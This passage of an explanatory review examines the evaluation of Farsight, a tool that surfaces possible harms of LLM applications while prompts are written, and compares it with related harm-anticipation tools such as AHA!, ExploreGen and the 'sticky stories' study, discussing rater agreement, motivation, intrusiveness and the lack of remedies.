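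That conclusion depends on ratings that barely agree with each other. The researchers measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighting makes large disagreements count for more, so that a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. In other words, raters disagreed about severity only 9% less than they would have by chance. For seven of the 21 pairs of raters, kappa for severity was below zero. (One caption in the paper gives the averages as 0.11 and 0.10, which makes no practical difference.)

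One participant suggested that a wrong article summary might harm a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4. Both averages are a middling 2.67, which obscures the disagreement between the rater who dismissed the harm and the two who took it seriously.

Wang and colleagues reply that such disagreement is to be expected because people judge harm from their own experience. A rater who knew how journalists use LLMs, for instance, might have taken this harm more seriously. They point to hate speech research in which annotators with different backgrounds also disagree, and argue that more or better raters would not solve the problem. Ideally, they would involve people whom an application could affect.

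This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing the raters' backgrounds with their scores. The distribution of scores may also have lowered kappa. In the sample of rated harms that they published, 3 is by far the most common score, and kappa tends to be low when raters give nearly everything the same score. Disagreement is also not inevitable. Govers and colleagues had five people rate each item and reported an agreement of 0.71, but they used Kendall's W, which measures whether raters put items in a similar order and is not directly comparable with kappa. They also replaced raters who failed attention and comprehension checks.

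Whatever the cause, the ratings are too noisy to show that quality stayed the same. With 14 people per tool, the researchers could easily have missed a real fall or improvement in quality. They describe the ratings as an initial step and not as sole proof of the tool's value.

The rating was also less blind than the researchers intended. The rating sheets did not name the tool, but many harms exported from Farsight began with a sentence such as "Hate groups use it to identify potential recruits", so the four authors who rated them could probably recognise the style. This did not produce a false positive result, since Farsight's harms did not score significantly higher, but it is another reason not to rely on the scores.

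### How far the findings reach

All 42 participants worked for one large technology company, because the study required experience with a particular prompt-writing tool. Wang and colleagues expect the results to apply to other prompt writers in the technology industry, and call for research with teachers, students and creative writers. Results for those groups are hard to predict. A teacher might learn more from Farsight than an engineer does, or might be less able to tell a plausible harm from a silly one.

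Participants took the unaided test immediately after using a tool, so Farsight's categories could still have been fresh in their minds. Nobody knows whether they would have remembered the categories a month later.

The study also did not test Farsight in everyday work, the situation it was designed for. The researchers explained the tool, asked people to look for harms and set aside time for it. A prompt writer at work, who has none of this help, may never click on the alert. The study also provides no evidence about whether people would keep noticing the symbol after weeks of seeing it, even though habituation was one of the main problems the team set out to solve. One participant thought the panels would be educational even if they were "just sitting there", but that was a prediction after a single session.

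The study did not measure whether anyone built a safer application. The researchers supplied the features for the exercise, so participants had no application of their own to change. Some participants still suggested remedies without being asked. For the toxicity classifier, they proposed letting people appeal when a moderator removes their posts, having a human review the classifier's decisions and collecting more varied examples for the prompt. One said they would reconsider whether to develop the feature at all.

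## How Farsight compares with other tools for anticipating harm

Other research teams have built tools that help people foresee a technology's effects. The tools start from different material, which affects the kinds of harm they can find and who is likely to use them.

### Four related tools

AHA!, short for Anticipating Harms of AI, appeared in 2023 and is the tool most similar to Farsight. A user describes a planned deployment, such as a system that screens job applicants. An LLM then lists stakeholders, such as the applicant, the hiring manager and the applicant's family, and AHA! pairs each of them with each error on a list that the user supplies. It turns every pair into a short second-person story, such as one in which you are a qualified applicant and the system rejects you. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, had crowd workers and GPT-3, an early LLM, complete these stories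 by describing the harm.

Farsight first identifies possible uses, whereas AHA! starts with a given use and examines errors. For the toxicity classifier, AHA! could distinguish false positives, such as a harmless post that a moderator removes, from false negatives, such as a threat that stays online. Buçinca and colleagues found that these two types of error led to different harms. But AHA! would probably not identify the possibility that a hate group could use the classifier to find recruits. In pilot tests, crowd workers and GPT-3 described problematic uses when a story left the use unclear. The researchers wanted them to describe consequences instead, so they made the stories more specific.

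For AHA!, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 harms for five scenarios, including loan applications and disease diagnosis. Their combined set was more varied than either set alone. This gives reason to doubt that an LLM's list is complete, and supports letting Farsight users add their own entries. Nine responsible AI professionals then reviewed the harms. They believed they would not have thought of some of them, but also suggested that AHA! may turn thinking up harms into a "potentially demanding review problem".

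An average of more than 800 harms per scenario is a lot to review, although the experiments probably covered more variations than a practitioner would need. Farsight's default tree shows at most 30 harms. One participant in its study liked not having to face "everything all at once".

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) starts from a technology instead of a planned application. GPT-4 generated uses of facial recognition in 46 domains, such as education and social media, and labelled each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, with a reason. ExploreGen kept only the realistic uses and classified them under the EU AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Twelve developers and 13 compliance experts assessed the results, and the compliance experts judged 94.5% of the classifications correct. The figure might be lower for other technologies,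 since facial recognition was contentious while the Act was being drafted and the Act addresses it directly.

Two features of ExploreGen might have improved Farsight. The first discards unlikely uses, which could have removed the suggestion that scammers might use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes, though some of Farsight's participants found even far-fetched suggestions useful. The second classifies uses by legal risk, which gives users a standard outside their own judgement. The developers in the study by Herdel and colleagues, who did not see the classifications, considered most uses only slightly risky for society, but more than half of those uses were high-risk or prohibited under the Act. Farsight asks users to rate severity themselves, so developers like these might mark serious harms as minor.

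BLIP, like Farsight's Incident Panel, relies on past events. Tang and colleagues describe it as a system that extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarises and categorises them for researchers to explore. Such summaries might have suited the participants in Farsight's study who did not want to read whole articles.

IBM's responsible prompting recommender suggests sentences to add to or remove from a prompt before the user sends it to a model. The user can act on these suggestions immediately, but improving the prompt's wording does not identify who might be affected by the application.

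| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | When people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight | A prompt | Incident reports, uses, stakeholders and harms | While writing the prompt |
| AHA! | A deployment scenario and a list of errors | Harms for each stakeholder and error | Before development or deployment |
| ExploreGen | A technology | Uses, each with a legal risk class | Early in design |
| BLIP | Online articles | Summaries of past consequences, by category | While considering the implications of a project |
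| IBM's recommender | A prompt | Suggested changes to the prompt | While writing the prompt |

Farsight's evaluation was more ambitious than those of AHA! and ExploreGen. For AHA!, Buçinca and colleagues analysed the generated harms and asked professionals what they thought of them. For ExploreGen, Herdel and colleagues asked practitioners to rate the generated uses. Wang's team also measured how well people could anticipate harms on their own after using Farsight. The result has the weaknesses described earlier, but neither of the other studies measured this.

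### Farsight's claim to be first

Wang and colleagues call Farsight "the first *in situ* interactive harm envisioning tool". They say they extended the AHA! framework by moving it to where people write prompts, making it work for tasks other than classification, and testing it with 42 users.

Before Farsight, at least one other tool raised ethical questions inside software that developers were already using. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an extension for JupyterLab, a program for computational notebooks, that Bhat and colleagues introduced in 2023. The extension nudges data scientists to complete the documentation of their models, particularly the sections on ethics. Unlike Farsight, it does not generate possible harms for them to explore.

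The claim therefore seems correct if "harm envisioning" is taken literally. Govers and colleagues later searched the research literature for AI tools that support impact assessment, which identifies a system's benefits, risks and remedies. Of the eight studies they found, only the one on AHA! predates Farsight, and AHA! is a separate exercise. Farsight was new mainly because it combined two existing ideas, generating descriptions of possible harms and placing reminders inside a working tool.

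### Reaching people who are not interested

Farsight depends on people clicking its symbol, and the study's participants may have been unusually willing to do so. Nahar and colleagues suspect that Farsight, AHA! and BLIP work better for developers who already care about responsible AI. Such people are more likely to volunteer for a study, and the earlier evaluations did not control for motivation.

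Wang's team recruited participants through AI-related mailing lists and referrals, then chose from 61 respondents based on availability. Many participants said they had never tried to foresee an AI feature's harms before, so this was not a group of specialists. They may still have been interested in doing so, but the team did not measure their interest.

In 2023, Nahar and colleagues observed meetings at an organisation that had templates, training and a team to promote responsible AI, all of which data scientists mostly ignored. When asked about possible concerns, one immediately answered that the project had none. One developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. The researchers conjecture that news coverage had led people to think responsible AI was mainly about race and gender, so they dismissed it when their project involved neither. If so, Farsight's panel of news reports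 could reinforce the impression that AI harms happen in other people's projects.

Their alternative was "sticky stories", narratives about the user's own system that are concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility lift because few people use it. The lift breaks down during a shareholder meeting and traps a disabled employee for hours. An LLM produces the stories by combining types of harm with stakeholders, including unexpected ones, and rewriting the results to make them less typical. The story-generating system then favours unusual stories and picks the most severe.

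To find people who were not already motivated, the researchers advertised the study as being about machine learning evaluation, not responsible AI, and screened out volunteers with a strong interest in responsible AI. They analysed results from 29 practitioners, who each looked for harms in their own project. Each practitioner did one task without stories and a second task, on a different type of harm, with two stories. The researchers randomly assigned them either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length that an LLM had written from a simple prompt.

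| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

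Participants spent 11% more time on the task with ordinary stories and 207% more with sticky ones. Both groups did the task with stories second, so practice could explain part of any change within a group, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the groups.

However, the percentages exaggerate that difference, because the sticky-story group happened to spend less time on the first task and found fewer categories of harm in it, which left more to add. Over both tasks, it found an average of 2.19 categories, against 1.54 for the other group. That is still a considerable advantage, but much smaller than the gap between 1.38 and 0.31. Time is also an imperfect measure of interest, because participants could request more stories, and one who read five spent 31 minutes on the task.

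Participants' comments while working suggest that they spent the extra time on more than reading. Those with ordinary stories often skimmed them, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a scenario. A participant with sticky stories had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code generation and called one story "very implausible", but later recognised that their system might favour code written in English.

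Two months later, the researchers sent a follow-up survey to 25 participants and received nine replies. The six from the sticky-story group described concrete changes, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or having experts review data. The three from the other group reported doing little. This is weak evidence, since people who had acted may have been more likely to reply, but few studies of these tools have looked at what participants did afterwards.

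The experiment did not directly test Farsight, whose generated harms are single sentences arranged in a tree. Only five of the participants were already motivated, too few to show whether ordinary stories are enough for such people. For people who are not already motivated, the experiment does suggest that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Farsight repeatedly generates the harm that somebody "may feel frustrated or anxious", which is neither surprising nor severe and is unlikely to persuade a reluctant engineer.

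More dramatic examples also have drawbacks. In a separate comparison of 240 stories, 78% of the sticky stories counted as surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones, but relevance fell from 98% to 89%. Nahar and colleagues found some of the sticky stories overly dramatic. A tool that selects for severity could also distort people's idea of which harms are likely.

### Interruption and dependence

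Making a tool more insistent is another way to reach people who ignore it, but they may not welcome the interruptions. In design workshops, Govers and colleagues tried an AI assistant that added ideas to a team's shared digital board every five to seven minutes. Participants found the pop-ups "intrusive", and one called them "patronising". The pop-ups also disrupted discussion when people stopped to read them. The researchers changed the assistant to offer help only on request and, early in a session, to give hints instead of complete ideas.

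Farsight is less intrusive than that first assistant, because most of it stays hidden until someone clicks. A person working alone also has no conversation to interrupt. But once the sidebar is open, the user sees complete uses and harms before thinking of any. Participants in the workshops often wanted to develop their own ideas first, and one worried that the AI's suggestions would steer the team away from ideas it might otherwise have had. The professionals who reviewed AHA! disagreed about whether people should see generated harms at the start or use them to check their own list.

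Govers and colleagues then tested the revised assistant in ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams assessed a companion chatbot for emotional support, and four assessed a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams in each set had the assistant. All the teams listed benefits and risks, then proposed ways to prevent or reduce the risks.

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more entries. Outside raters gave their entries higher average scores on six of eight measures, including plausibility and severity, but not on the two measures of creativity. For the kidney system, the published counts show a 41% increase, although the paper's text gives 22%. Quality improved little. The risks were more specific to the system and the mitigations more effective, but the benefits were less specific. Each condition had only two or three teams, so one particularly productive team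 could have affected any of these results.

The difference between the two applications is still plausible, because most people can judge whether a suggestion about a chatbot makes sense, while few know how hospitals allocate kidneys. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team can put its suggestions in context and build on them. This is a concern for Farsight, whose users may be least able to check its suggestions about high-stakes uses. A designer trying out a medical prompt alone, for example, may have no one nearby who can recognise a bad suggestion.

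The workshops also give some evidence about dependence. Although the assistant could have done the whole task, teams came up with most of their ideas themselves and used it mainly when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant noticed that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Prompt writers often work quickly, so they might also be less critical of Farsight's list. Farsight's own study found no sign that people became less able to find harms unaided, but each person had used it for only one session.

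Farsight might reduce both problems by asking users for one use and one possible harm before showing its own, so that they have something to compare with the generated list. But the extra step would probably make some people close the window.

### Harms without remedies

Wang and colleagues cite five participants who complained that Farsight offered no remedies for the harms it showed, or who said they felt worse because they did not know what to do. One was glad to learn about possible misuses but felt anxious, disappointed and unable to do much about them. Another felt scared and overwhelmed by the number of harms. A third warned that people have an "empathy quota", and that raising their concern without offering any action might displace "more impactful efforts". These comments came from interviews, and the researchers did not measure anxiety, so it is unclear how common such feelings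 were.

After the study, Wang and colleagues responded to the complaint by adding links to existing safety resources, which users see when they export their list of harms. These links give general guidance, so users still have to work out what to do about a particular harm.

They also suggest that fear might have motivated participants, several of whom proposed remedies without being asked. Security researchers sometimes use fear to persuade people to protect themselves. Fear seems more likely to work when people can act on the warning. Nahar and colleagues showed people severe harms but also had them consider mitigations for their own projects. One participant decided that filtering the training data would be "pretty painless to deploy".

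Later tools offer more help of this kind. RiskLens suggests mitigations alongside its incidents, and the assistant in the workshops by Govers and colleagues could generate mitigations for a team's risks. Workshop participants also rated how anxious they would feel being responsible for the system, and how comfortable they would be using it or recommending it to someone close to them.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
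|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Anxiety (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| Comfort using or recommending it (1–5) | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

People in the chatbot teams with AI were significantly less anxious than those in the teams without it, and one recalled "not seeing these risks as unmanageable". Having mitigations cannot by itself explain the difference, because every team wrote them. The number of mitigations cannot fully explain it either, because AI-assisted teams listed twice as many as the others for the kidney system, yet anxiety hardly differed.

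The benefits may have mattered more than the risks. Chatbot teams that used AI listed more than twice as many benefits as those without it, but only a fifth more risks. One participant reported becoming more aware of the chatbot's benefits. Farsight covers only harms, which may partly explain why it left some people discouraged. Adding benefits would give a fuller picture of an application but could also make a harmful one look acceptable.

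Lower anxiety is not necessarily a good result. The AI-assisted teams were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative, even though they had listed more risks. That confidence is reasonable if their mitigations would work, but nobody implemented them, and raters only judged how effective the written mitigations sounded.

A prompt writer may also be unable to carry out the remedy for a harm. Someone working on the toxicity classifier can add non-toxic examples, and a tool like IBM's could suggest better wording, but neither would stop a police force from using the finished classifier to look for terrorists. Preventing that requires deciding who gets access to the classifier, which a prompt writer often has no authority to do.
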